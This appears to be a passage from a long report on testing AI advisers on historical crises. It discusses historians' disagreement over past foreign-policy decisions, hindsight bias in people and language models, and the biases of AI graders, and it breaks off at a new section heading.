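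Even if sound procedure is strongly linked to good results in governments, the link might not hold for written advice. The historical studies scored what groups of officials did, including whether they looked for missing information, which an adviser with a fixed case file can't do. Officials who compare several options may also change their minds as they argue. An AI system may instead list the options only to justify a conclusion it has already reached, in which case the comparison is unlikely to have improved its recommendation.

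If advisers with higher rubric scores also make better forecasts from the same files, easier crises can't explain the link, though they could in the historical studies. More capable systems might still both write better memos and forecast better. To find out whether the procedure itself helps, a tester should give the same system the same file with and without instructions to follow the procedure.

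## Whether historians agree on which choices were sound

Grading advice would be much easier if historians agreed on which choices in past crises were sound, because a tester could then count how often an adviser recommended those choices. Historians know the records of those crises best, but they also know how each one ended, so the tester has to find out exactly what they agree about.

### The survey of American decisions

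In October and November 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked members of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations to name the best and worst foreign policy decisions in the country's history. It published the results in January 2026. In *The Survey*, the Council explains that all participants chose from the same list of 120 decisions, running from the Revolution to the end of Donald Trump's first term. They ranked the ten that "did the most to advance U.S. national interests and values", and then the ten that did the most harm. First place earned ten points, second place nine, and so on down to one. Of the 360 members who took part, 346 ranked the best decisions and 331 the worst.

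The Council on Foreign Relations' *All Foreign Decisions* (2026) gives the rankings. These are the top tens:

| Rank | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marshall Plan (1948) | Invasion of Iraq (2003) |
| 2 | Creation of the United Nations (1945) | Combat forces to Vietnam (1965) |
| 3 | Alliance with France (1778) | Indian Removal Act (1830) |
| 4 | Louisiana Purchase (1803) | Support for the coup in Iran (1953) |
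| 5 | Lend-Lease Act (1941) | Senate rejection of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) |
| 6 | Creation of NATO (1949) | Forcible removal of the Cherokee (1838) |
| 7 | Creation of the Bretton Woods system (1944) | Withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement (2017) |
| 8 | Ban on importing slaves (1807) | Limits on Jewish refugees from Germany (1939–44) |
| 9 | Monroe Doctrine (1823) | Gulf of Tonkin Resolution (1964) |
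| 10 | Handling of the Cuban missile crisis (1962) | Bombing of Nagasaki (1945) |

The Berlin airlift came thirteenth among the best decisions.

The question was about consequences, so a historian who ranked a reckless gamble that advanced American interests above a careful decision that harmed them was answering it correctly. That ranking is not evidence of outcome bias, but it also isn't an answer key for grading the leaders' reasoning, because nobody asked whether they had reasoned well. The survey's home page, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 10 Best and 10 Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions*, likewise describes the best decisions as those that "left the most positive legacies".

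The Louisiana Purchase shows the difference. At the launch event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America at 250 Series* (2026), the survey's director, James Lindsay, explained that American envoys had gone to Paris to buy New Orleans. Napoleon's representative surprised them by offering the whole territory. Accepting was probably wise, but the envoys had not planned to double the size of the country. An adviser who recommended an offer for New Orleans alone would have been recommending the envoys' own plan.

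Lindsay also faced a version of the test that Jervis applied to the Iraq inquiries when the chairman asked whether the invasion would still have ranked worst if the Americans had found weapons of mass destruction. Lindsay didn't know, but pointed out that the invasion had also led to a long and costly occupation. That may well be the right reason to put it first on a list of harmful decisions. But the occupation counts in grading advice from 2002 only as far as an adviser could have foreseen it.

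Some respondents may have considered process anyway. The bombing of Nagasaki ranked as a worse decision than the bombing of Hiroshima, which came sixteenth, although the Hiroshima bomb killed more people. Mary Dudziak, a legal historian who advised on the survey, gave a reason on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *America at 250*: nobody stopped after Hiroshima to see how the Japanese government would respond, and the military moved the second bombing forward two days because of the weather forecast. That is a criticism of the process, but a historian who thinks the first bomb helped to end the war and the second added nothing would rank the bombings in the same order by consequences alone.

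The choice of the 120 decisions also depended on how things turned out. Lindsay's team found 543 decisions in ten major textbooks, cut them to 164 according to their significance, and had a committee of twelve historians settle the final list. Textbooks mostly cover decisions that led to something, so they leave out terrible risks that did no harm and went unnoticed, as well as many sensible decisions to do nothing. Dudziak notes that the list doesn't include the United States not using nuclear weapons in Korea, which she considers one of the best things that happened.

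### The votes behind the ranking

The historians agreed strongly on the top-ranked decisions. About 90 per cent put the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild western Europe, among their ten best decisions, and about 88 per cent put Iraq among their ten worst. Agreement dropped quickly further down the rankings. Lindsay said that more than half chose the Louisiana Purchase, which ranked fourth.

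Most historians probably did not list the item that came tenth. An audience member at the launch quoted the score for the missile crisis as 468 points out of a possible 3,460. If the historians who listed it gave it 5.5 points on average, the midpoint of the scale, only about 85 of the 346 listed it, or roughly a quarter.

Suppose the share of historians naming a decision fell steadily from 90 per cent for first place to 25 per cent for tenth. Two historians picked at random would then have had four or five of their ten choices in common. That is far more than the one or so they would share by picking blindly from 120 decisions, but the profession would still be well short of a settled view.

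A points system can also give the same score to a decision that everyone mildly approves of and one that divides people. If 30 historians out of 100 rank a decision first and the other 70 leave it out, it gets 300 points, the same as a decision that all 100 rank eighth. Even if those 70 put the divisive decision on their worst lists, its place among the best would not change, because the council didn't subtract a decision's "worst" score from its "best" score.

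Historians seem to have disagreed to some extent about which choices were sound. Of the 120 decisions, 111 received at least one historian's vote as among the best and 101 received at least one as among the worst, so at least 92 received both (111 + 101 − 120 = 92). A single eccentric vote is enough to put a decision in this group, so the overlap doesn't show that disagreement was widespread. No decision appears in the top 25 of both lists, so the most admired decisions are probably not also the most criticized.

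The council's explanation of its method doesn't break down the split by decision. Christopher Nichols, the historian who chaired the advisory committee, said at the launch that readers could download the full list with its weighted scores. Comparing the two scores for each decision would identify the divisive ones, but it wouldn't show whether supporters and critics disagreed about what happened, what else could have happened, or what the country should have wanted.

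### Agreeing because they know the ending

When historians agree, the tester has to ask whether they would have agreed without knowing the outcome. In the large replication of the bypass experiment, ratings of the physician's decision were 1.10 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded than when the patient died. If historians reacted as strongly, and good and bad outcomes each accounted for half of that gap, a group that would have split evenly on whether a decision was sound would favor it 71 to 29 after a good outcome and oppose it 71 to 29 after a bad one. Any two historians would then agree 59 per cent of the time instead of 50, although none of them had learned anything about how well the leader reasoned.

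Historians have read much more than the people in that experiment. This might protect them, but some of what they have read makes the problem worse. In the podcast, Lindsay praised Kennedy for taking his time over Cuba, and said that using force would have been a very bad idea because the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons there. Kennedy's advisers did not know this, so it can't count against an adviser who recommended a strike.

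A decision's known success does not always raise its reputation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation About the Best and Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions*, Lindsay writes that people sometimes overlook successful policies because they succeeded, since events can look inevitable afterwards. His examples are the first President Bush's management of the Soviet collapse and of German reunification. At the launch, Lindsay recalled that people had worried a united Germany would tear Europe apart, and said he believed the British and French leaders had both opposed reunification. Someone who now thinks reunification was always going to end peacefully will see little skill in Bush's handling of it.

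Here creeping determinism works against outcome bias. The good result makes the choice look better, but the leader looks less impressive because the result now seems easy to have achieved. Lindsay presents this as an impression, and the rankings support it only modestly, since the two decisions came seventeenth and eighteenth out of 120. A grader could still make the same mistake with a memo by giving no credit for a correct judgment that now seems obvious.

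The historians' own times probably influenced them as well. Five of the ten best decisions created or supported the international order of the 1940s, and Nichols thinks historians value that order so highly because of the world they live in now. Dudziak wondered whether dislike of Richard Nixon had reduced the votes for his opening to China, which came fourteenth. Neither tested these ideas, but a survey in another decade might well have produced a different list from the same facts.

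### Other ways to choose the worst decision

*America's Worst Foreign Policy Decisions*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, uses a different standard, under which an especially stupid decision is an unforced error that most other politicians of the time would have avoided. Its choice is Thomas Jefferson's Embargo Act of 1807, which stopped trade with Britain and France and wrecked the American economy for no gain. Vietnam does not qualify, because the writer thinks any major American politician would have blundered into it.

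This is closer to process grading than the council's question is, because it compares leaders with other people who faced the same situation. But it excuses any mistake that was common enough, and someone has to judge what the others would have done. Some of the evidence on Vietnam also counts against the blog's view. According to Lindsay, most American allies tried to tell President Johnson that the war was a bad idea, and neither Johnson nor McNamara believed that they would win it. An adviser who recommended staying out in 1965 would have had plenty of support.

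The same post objects that moral judgments drove much of the worst list. It argues that the removal of Native Americans was evil but worked for the United States. The council had asked about "interests and values" together, so a historian could condemn removal without deciding whether it had served American interests. Two historians who agreed on the facts might therefore rank it very differently, depending on how they weighed interests against values.

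Another critic doubts that people can rank these decisions separately. Duck of Minerva's *The Best and Worst of U.S. Foreign Policy(?)* (2026) finds it odd to praise the Louisiana Purchase and condemn the Indian Removal Act, because taking the land was always quite likely to lead to pushing out the people who lived there. The post accepts that removal was still a choice. It is hard for a tester to decide how far ahead an adviser should have looked. An adviser in 1803 who recommended the purchase without mentioning the inhabitants left out something important, even though removal under the Act came a generation later.

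### Presidents whose reputations changed

Historians have ranked presidents since 1948, long enough to show how stable their judgments are. Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Franklin Roosevelt have taken the top three places in nearly every major survey. Lower rankings have changed much more. The broadcaster C-SPAN has asked historians and other observers to score presidents on ten qualities, such as crisis leadership and international relations. Ulysses Grant rose from 33rd in its 2000 survey to 20th in 2021, while Andrew Jackson, who signed the Indian Removal Act, fell from 13th to 22nd.

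Both men had been dead for more than a century, so no new outcome can explain the changes. Historians had written new studies of both, but the most likely explanation is that they now give more weight to how a president treated Black and Native Americans. Grant, for example, had used federal power against the Ku Klux Klan.

Dwight Eisenhower's rise in the rankings has more to do with new evidence. Historians placed him in the lower half of the presidents in a survey that Arthur Schlesinger published in 1962, and C-SPAN's respondents put him fifth in 2021. In between, scholars gained access to his private papers, which showed that he had directed policy much more actively than he let the public see. Later events may also have helped, since a president who kept out of a major war looks better after Vietnam.

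Scholars' party loyalties affect their judgments of recent presidents most. In the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project, a survey of 154 scholars, Republicans ranked Ronald Reagan 5th and Democrats ranked him 18th. Democrats ranked Joe Biden 13th and Republicans ranked him 30th. Party made little difference to the rankings of most earlier presidents. Republicans were probably a small minority of the respondents, so their rankings are less reliable. Still, a tester who asks historians about a crisis from the past forty years should expect their politics to affect their answers.

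These rankings cover whole presidencies, so they are only indirect evidence about single decisions. A president can rank highly despite a disastrous choice, and good choices can do little to help an unpopular president. Harry Truman left office with very low public approval, yet three of the top six decisions in the council's survey date from his presidency.

### Histories of the same meeting

Tetlock and colleagues' 1992 study of groupthink bears on the narrower question of whether historians describe the same group in similar ways. The researchers coded ten cases as historians saw them, using a Q sort, in which a coder arranges a fixed set of statements by how accurately they describe something.

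If historians had contradicted one another about everything, their accounts would have been unlikely to match Janis's own labels. Accounts of the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the groupthink pattern, as Esser reports, but those of the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces seized in 1975, did not. Esser gives no figure for how closely two historians' accounts of the same case matched. Historians also read each other's work and use the same memoirs, so several books that agree may contain little more evidence than one.

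The result for appeasement depends on which books the researchers chose, because historians have changed their minds about it more than once.

### Munich, 1938

In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He hoped this would prevent war. Adolf Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939 and invaded Poland that September.

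Early judgments of Chamberlain were harsh. In *Guilty Men*, published under a pseudonym in 1940, three journalists blamed him and his colleagues for leaving Britain unprepared. Winston Churchill later argued in his memoirs that firmness could have prevented the war. Both accounts relied on what happened after Munich, and Churchill had a reputation as Chamberlain's leading critic to protect.

In 1967 Parliament cut the closure period for most government papers from fifty years to thirty, and historians could soon read the cabinet records of 1938. The records made Chamberlain look much more constrained. In March 1938 the chiefs of staff had advised that Britain and its possible allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. The Treasury feared that faster rearmament would ruin the economy, and the dominions, such as Canada and South Africa, did not want to fight over the Sudetenland.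 Many historians concluded that Chamberlain had made a reasonable choice among bad options.

A. J. P. Taylor had already attacked the standard account in 1961, before the archives opened, and their opening did not settle the matter. In *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), R. A. C. Parker used the same records to argue that Chamberlain had real alternatives, above all a firm alliance with France and others to deter Hitler. Parker thought Chamberlain rejected them because he believed in his own policy, and kept to it after many of his colleagues had begun to doubt it.

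Much of the remaining dispute is about how a war in 1938 would have gone. By waiting a year, Britain gained modern fighters and a better radar network. But Germany no longer faced the Czechoslovak army and its border fortifications, and it took over Czech tanks and arms factories. Historians have no way to test whether the gains outweighed the losses.

Suppose a tester writes a case file that ends just before Munich and asks a historian for the correct answer. In 1950 the historian would probably have said to resist, and in 1975 might well have said to concede. Since 1993 the answer would depend on which historian the tester asked. The same memo from an adviser would therefore get different marks in different years. Under process grading, the opening of the archives instead improves the case file, which should include the chiefs' warning. An adviser who recommended resistance should then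 have to explain why the chiefs were too pessimistic or why the risk was worth taking anyway.

### Why historians defend hindsight

Many historians would say that knowing what came later is part of their job. Nichols told the launch audience that historians learn to distrust quick judgments and "wait to see what outcomes look like". He was surprised that the ten worst decisions already included the withdrawal from the Paris agreement, because it might look better or worse in 25 years.

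The philosopher Arthur Danto made a more general argument in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down as it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that sentence refers to events still to come. A historian who gave up hindsight could not call anything a beginning, a turning point or a cause. Similarly, nobody in July 1948 could have known that the airlift would be remembered as a Western victory in the Cold War.

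Danto's argument is convincing about what an event turned out to mean, but it doesn't follow that hindsight helps us judge what someone should have done. A historian can say that the Munich Agreement brought war closer, if the evidence supports that, and still think that Chamberlain made the best choice open to him. In grading, the proper use of hindsight is to show where in the record to look, as it did for the Iraq inquiries.

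Historians are prone to hindsight bias too. In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser suggest that everyone, including professional historians, plays down uncertainty to some degree when explaining the past. Historians have long warned each other about this, and a careful historian may do better than a casual reader. But historians look for the causes of what happened, and a good causal explanation tends to increase hindsight bias.

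### Facts, counterfactuals and values

A tester should find out why historians disagree before using their verdicts. Some disagreements concern facts, such as what the chiefs of staff told Chamberlain, and new documents can settle these. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a historian's conclusion that Churchill and Roosevelt effectively resolved the problem of Britain's First World War debts in 1940. Later work in British and American archives showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

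Such corrections can be large. Gill and colleagues quote the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who expected that "an enormous mass" of writing on the Soviet Union would have to be discarded once the archives opened. They want historians to predict what unopened files contain, state how confident they are, and then check. In one version, organizers would give historians the background to newly released documents and ask them to predict the contents. Historians rarely do this now, so nobody knows how accurate they would be. The results would give a tester some basis for trusting one historian's account over another's, at least on questions of fact.

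If historians disagree about a fact, the tester can correct the case file as new evidence appears, but only if the leader could have known the fact before the cut-off date.

Disagreements about counterfactuals are harder to resolve, and agreement on a verdict can hide them. The Marshall Plan is the clearest example. According to The American Interest (2018), few people dispute its success, and industrial production in the participating countries was 64 per cent higher at the end of 1951 than in 1947. But scholars disagree about how far the plan caused the recovery and how far it sped up one that had already started. The historian Niall Ferguson has speculated that western Europe could have recovered without it.

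The effect of the decision with the most support in the survey thus remains uncertain. If Ferguson is right, an adviser in 1947 who called the aid unnecessary had a reasonable argument, and it would be unfair to mark the advice wrong because 90 per cent of historians admire the plan. Nichols suggested that the vote on Nagasaki also depends on a counterfactual. Historians probably assume that, with more time, the Japanese officials who wanted peace would have grown stronger. A tester can ask historians to write down such assumptions with rough probabilities, and give the adviser credit for any estimate within the range they consider reasonable.

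Historians can also agree on all the facts and likely consequences but still disagree about values. One may think avoiding war in 1938 was worth the sacrifice of Czechoslovakia's defences, while another thinks no government had the right to bargain them away. Neither more archival evidence nor averaging the two answers will resolve this disagreement. The tester has to state in the case file what the leader wanted and how much risk was acceptable, or let the adviser choose the goals and grade only whether the advice serves them.

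Historians are much better placed to give graders evidence about a decision than to judge whether it was sound. They can establish what a leader had been told by a given date, which options officials took seriously, and who objected and why. Two historians who disagree about whether Chamberlain was right can usually agree on what the chiefs of staff advised in March 1938, and a grader can check a memo against that advice.

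## Language models as graders of historical advice

Historians and diplomats have limited time to grade memos. Suppose a tester gives files on 50 crises to 20 AI advisers and runs each adviser five times per file, because models' answers often vary. If three people each spend 20 minutes grading every one of the 5,000 memos, the grading takes 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A language model can apply the same rubric to all the memos far faster and more cheaply, and fatigue doesn't make its grading more lenient.

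A model may grade a memo consistently but wrongly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared seven language models with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each model had to pick the better of two answers. The typed models were more consistent than the 2026 language models and 37 times cheaper. But when the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. The 2026 language models were less biased, and rarely changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

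An AI grader can also rank work well while marking it far too harshly. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which turns hospital notes into timelines of psychiatric patients' lives, an AI judge flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries, and human annotators upheld only 39 of them. Yet its error counts ranked the summaries much as the humans' counts did, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A tester might therefore rely on such a grader to compare the quality of two advisers' memos, but not to judge whether either adviser is good enough to use.

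### Hindsight in language models

Researchers can run Fischhoff's kind of experiment on a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) includes a test in which the model estimates what independent evaluators would say about some quantity. A second version of the question also gives the model the true value, which the evaluators do not know. If the model's estimate of their answers moves towards the true value, it shows hindsight bias. Grading past advice is a similar task. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, all now out of date, for 30 biases and found signs of every bias in at least some of the models.

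Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones. Jhang took 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked about them in four ways:

- **Foresight:** the model reads only the situation and estimates how likely an outcome is.
- **Reconstruction with an instruction:** the model learns that the outcome happened, but must set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
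- **Reconstruction without the instruction:** the model gets the same question about the past, but nobody tells it to ignore the outcome.
- **Confirmation:** the model learns that the outcome happened and then answers the foresight question again, so the right answer is 100 per cent.

Every question went to the model in a new conversation, so it had no access to its earlier estimate. Jhang's main measure is the average change in estimated probability from foresight to reconstruction across the two outcomes. If a model gave the outcomes 60 and 30 per cent in foresight, and 57 and 28 per cent after learning that each had happened, the changes would be −3 and −2 points, for an average shift of −2.5. Hindsight bias would make the shift positive.

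It was negative in all four setups where Jhang formally tested for it. The table shows the upper end of each confidence interval, and the effect of dropping the instruction where Jhang could confirm that effect.

| Model | Shift when told to ignore the outcome (upper bound) | Change when the instruction is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.23 points | None confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.84 points | +3.93 points |
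| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.29 points | None confirmed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −2.42 points | +0.85 points |

Fischhoff's students, who also tried to ignore the ending, rated it 9.2 points more likely than did students who had not heard it. These models rated it slightly less likely than they had in foresight. Even without the instruction to ignore the ending, they did not show a bias as large as the students'. Gemini at high reasoning averaged 3.97 points below its foresight rating with the instruction, so adding the 0.85-point effect of dropping it still leaves Gemini about three points below. Sonnet could have ended up at most about two points above its foresight rating.

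The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The models may have seen the situations in training, since they come from a public collection. The wording of the question or noise in the foresight estimates could also have contributed. Overcorrection would be a fault in a grader too, because a grader that underestimates the original odds of success will rate a well-judged forecast as overconfident.

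The format of the answer mattered about as much as the instruction. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Gemini at high reasoning went from four points below foresight to half a point above. In the same format, gpt-oss-120b's average error on the confirmation question rose by 10.7 points, even though the question included the outcome. Testers who ask for several estimates to make a grader more careful should check that this helps.

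These results are good evidence that current models can set aside an outcome they have just read, at least for a simple event. They are much weaker evidence that models can do so when grading advice on historical crises. People show more hindsight bias when an outcome has a satisfying explanation, and an everyday situation described in a sentence or two offers little to explain. The models also had no reason to know beforehand which of the two outcomes would occur, whereas a model grading advice on the Berlin blockade has read about the airlift's success many times before it sees the memo.

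Some evidence suggests that models show hindsight bias with longer material. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, which found that when models compared clinical timelines, knowing the outcome shifted their judgments in a way consistent with hindsight bias. A patient's history resembles a crisis more than an everyday incident does, because events build on one another and the reader has to decide which of them mattered.

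Jhang measured estimates of likelihood, so the experiment does not show whether a model rates a decision higher because it turned out well. A tester could check this with a story like Baron and Hershey's, in which a bypass operation carries an 8 per cent risk of death. Their story is famous, so the tester should write a new one with different odds. The tester could state the risk, vary only the ending, and ask for each rating in a new conversation, so that the model, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, could not remember how it had rated the other version.

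### A right answer with broken reasoning

A model that focuses on whether the final answer is right may miss mistakes in the steps that led to it. Lukassen and colleagues call this "fallacy oversight" and take their test for it from an earlier benchmark by Ye and colleagues. That earlier work found that several irrelevant features of an answer swayed even strong AI judges of the time.

The test uses 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reach the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. The judge picks the better answer. The researchers then replace that answer's reasoning with a faulty version but keep its result. In their example, an answer says that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The judge should now prefer the other answer.

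Some verdicts change by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues also send each original question twice and adjust for this. Let *RR* be the share of verdicts that stay the same after the reasoning is broken, and *CR* the share that stay the same when nothing has changed. Then:

fallacy oversight = *RR* + *CR* − 1

Suppose a judge sticks with the broken answer in 30 cases out of 100 and repeats its verdict on unchanged questions in 98 out of 100. Its score is 0.30 + 0.98 − 1, or 0.28. Lukassen and colleagues count anything clearly above 0.05 as a bias. The language models they tested were two that represent the judges of 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

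In mathematics, the judge is at least right that the answer is correct, but the known outcome of a crisis can look like a correct answer when it is only one of the things that might have happened. A grader that pays too little attention to the steps would give high marks to the adviser who recommended a bigger airlift because the Soviets would give up within days. A model's performance on school problems is also a poor guide to how well it grades advice, because a capable model can work out the mathematics itself and spot the faulty step, but it can't work out what Stalin wanted.

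A tester can adapt the method to crises with little work. The tester takes a well-argued memo that recommends the airlift and replaces its main reason with a bad one, but keeps the recommendation. If the mark hardly falls, the grader is grading the recommendation rather than the reasoning. The tester should do the same with a memo that recommends the convoy, because a grader that marks down bad reasons only when they support the convoy is influenced by the outcome.

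### Good writing and poor decisions

AI graders can also give too little weight to the decision itself. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) compared systems that advise a university on which students need help. The systems used the records of 800 Open University students up to each of four dates in the course, and recommended either doing nothing or a step such as a reminder or a call from a tutor. An AI grader from DeepEval, a software package for evaluating language models, scored the recommendations and reasoning. Atkinson also checked whether each recommendation matched a fixed rule. The table averages the matches over the four dates.

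| System | Choices that match the rule | AI grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: GPT-4o with document search | 65% | 0.743 |
| B: GPT-4o with database search | 56% | 0.818 |
| C: GPT-4o with a structured summary of each student | 87% | 0.899 |
| D: a small trained model, with explanations by GPT-4o | 95% | 0.849 |
| E: the same trained model, with explanations by Granite 4.0 | 95% | 0.918 |

System B made the worst decisions, yet the AI grader scored it higher than A. Atkinson concludes that such graders reward fluent writing and fail to detect poor decisions. The table supports only a weaker claim, because the grader gave its highest score to E, which tied with D for the best decisions, and the rank correlation between decision quality and the grader's scores is about 0.7. The grader's ranking was therefore roughly right, though five systems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

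D and E are better evidence for Atkinson's point. They made identical choices, because the same small model made the choices for both, and differed only in who wrote the explanation. The AI grader still scored them 0.07 apart, about the same as the gap between A and B. Some scores in Atkinson's text differ from those in the table, so the exact gaps are not very reliable, but in both, B scored higher than A and E higher than D.

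The rule is also a doubtful standard. Atkinson calls it a hindsight rule because it considers whether the student eventually passed, although as printed this would rarely change its answer. It mostly applies cut-offs that Atkinson chose, such as a tutor call for anyone scoring below 40. Nobody checked whether a call would have helped. When the AI grader disagreed with the rule, the grader's answer may sometimes have been better. Atkinson also works for the company behind the study, and that company promotes the design used in D and E.

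On day 56, the rule called for action on about 30 per cent of students, but system C, whose decisions came from GPT-4o, recommended it for about 73 per cent. This should still worry anyone who tests crisis advice, because an impressive memo is easier to write about acting than about waiting. Bevin's argument in July 1948 that time was on the West's side was one of the better ones, but a grader biased toward bold plans might have marked it down.

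### Endings built into the written record

Language models learn about past crises mostly from texts by people who knew how they ended. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find the passages in news stories that bias a reader, describes how hindsight bias appears in writing. Typical signs are phrases such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and early warnings quoted without the doubts people had at the time. An account can report that the critics were right without showing the bias if it also explains why analysts were divided.

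Careful writers can avoid all the telltale phrases and still produce a biased account. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) explains how this could happen on Wikipedia, which requires a neutral point of view and sources that readers can check. Someone who knows the outcome looks for its causes, and so mostly finds evidence that points towards it. Every sentence in the article may be neutral and well sourced, yet together they make the outcome look inevitable. Other editors may not notice, because they know the outcome too.

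Oeberst and colleagues, whose results von der Beck summarizes, compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after the same events. Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but the later versions of articles about disasters made the disasters seem more likely and easier to foresee, perhaps because people have an especially strong need to explain disasters.

In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) examined 40 real articles and found the bias across a wider range of events. They also ran three experiments, each varying one possible cause, in which a total of 720 participants wrote or edited articles. The amount of bias depended on how strongly the event made people want an explanation and how much information they had about its causes. Giving the writers Wikipedia-style content policies made no detectable difference. Meuer and colleagues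 suspect that research reports, written expert opinions and coverage of disasters are especially prone to the bias.

Von der Beck found that more biased people wrote more biased texts, and that reading a biased article could increase a reader's hindsight bias. In *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information?*, part of this research, 446 people from Germany, Singapore, the United States, Vietnam, Japan and Sweden each read one of two versions of a Wikipedia article, and a second study used 144 people from the United States and Vietnam.

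A language model presumably picks up some of this bias from its training text, though nobody seems to have traced a model's hindsight bias to that source. If it does, the problem should be worst for famous failures such as the Iraq estimate, whose causes expert inquiries have described in detail. Training only on neutral, well-sourced text would probably not help much, since the bias can come from which facts an author includes.

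Hindsight can also affect the case file, because a tester has to write it from records that people often compiled after the event. Tests of medical AI have the same problem, since doctors may write up a case once they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) uses hospital records to audit the simulators in such tests and how researchers construct the cases.

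The choice of evidence can also reveal the answer. A tester who compiles a file of ten documents about Berlin, all of which turned out to matter, has already picked out the relevant evidence, which is much of the adviser's work. Similarly, a doctor has to decide which tests to order before knowing the diagnosis. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) examines how language models acquire clinical evidence.

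### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to answer as if it were July 1948 may not remove its hindsight. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to reason from an earlier date often still used knowledge that became available only later. Jhang cites another 2026 paper, by Li and colleagues, whose title begins "Simulated ignorance fails". It examined forecasting questions about events that the models could already have learned about in training.

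This is compatible with Jhang's own results because the experiments asked models to ignore different things. In Jhang's, the outcome was a single sentence that the model had just read, so the model could identify exactly what to disregard. Knowledge from training is spread through everything a model has learned about a subject. A model can leave out the date the blockade ended and still describe Stalin as cautious, because the books it learned from were written by people who knew he backed down.

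It is easier to detect the use of later knowledge when the evidence is labelled. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives every item in a patient's record a random four-character code. If a model is deciding as of Tuesday and cites the code of a test result from Wednesday, it has used hindsight. The researchers treat their count as a minimum, because a model can rely on a later result without citing it. Searching an AI grader's comments for mentions of 1949 would have the same limitation. It would catch a grader that writes "as the Soviets' retreat showed" but miss one that calls 35 per cent too low without mentioning the retreat.

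Leaving out the ending and changing the names may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias. In two studies, von der Beck found that people showed about as much hindsight bias when they had only a plausible guess about the outcome as when they knew it. If models behave similarly, a grader that only guesses the besieged city is Berlin could also be biased.

The risk is greatest when both the adviser and the grader are language models, because they have probably been trained on many of the same histories. Suppose an adviser has partly memorized the airlift's success and gives it an 80 per cent chance of lasting the winter. A grader with the same partial memory will rate that estimate as reasonable and mark down a more careful adviser that uses only the file and estimates 35 per cent. The two models' agreement would look like confirmation, even though both relied on the outcome.

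## Ways to limit the influence of the known outcome

The easiest remedy is to warn graders about hindsight and tell them to ignore the outcome, but this does little with human graders. Fischhoff's students still leaned towards the reported outcome after he told them to answer as if they did not know it, and warnings have worked no better in legal versions of the problem. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), which GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* appears to summarize, people decided whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who did not know what had happened, 24 per cent thought precautions were needed. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the city negligent, as did 56 per cent of a third group who also knew about the flood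 but were instructed to avoid hindsight bias.

Instructions are still worth giving because some graders think outcomes are supposed to count. Instructions can correct that misunderstanding, but they can't make graders see the odds in July 1948 as they would have without knowing the outcome.

How the tester lays out the task may matter more than a warning to disregard the outcome. Psychologists at Heidelberg University gave 90 people short scenarios, such as an attempt to influence a hurricane with a chemical, each with two possible outcomes. When the page didn't report an outcome, people gave the one reported later an average probability of 50 per cent. When the page reported the outcome and asked people to disregard it, the average was 59 per cent. The researchers then removed the outcome from these scenarios, showed them again and asked people to try not to use it. The average fell to 49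 per cent, although everyone had read the outcome moments earlier.

One explanation is that printing the outcome beside the question suggests that it is relevant, regardless of the instructions. Two weeks later, 64 of the participants answered again without seeing any outcomes. They averaged 63 per cent on scenarios they had last answered with the outcome shown and 54 per cent on those they had last answered without it, so their most recent answers seem to have influenced their new ones.

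This suggests that a tester should never print the outcome next to the memo. But the researchers had explained hindsight bias at the start, so people may have inferred from the second request which answer the researchers wanted. People would also find it harder to disregard everything they have read about Berlin.

### Thinking of other endings

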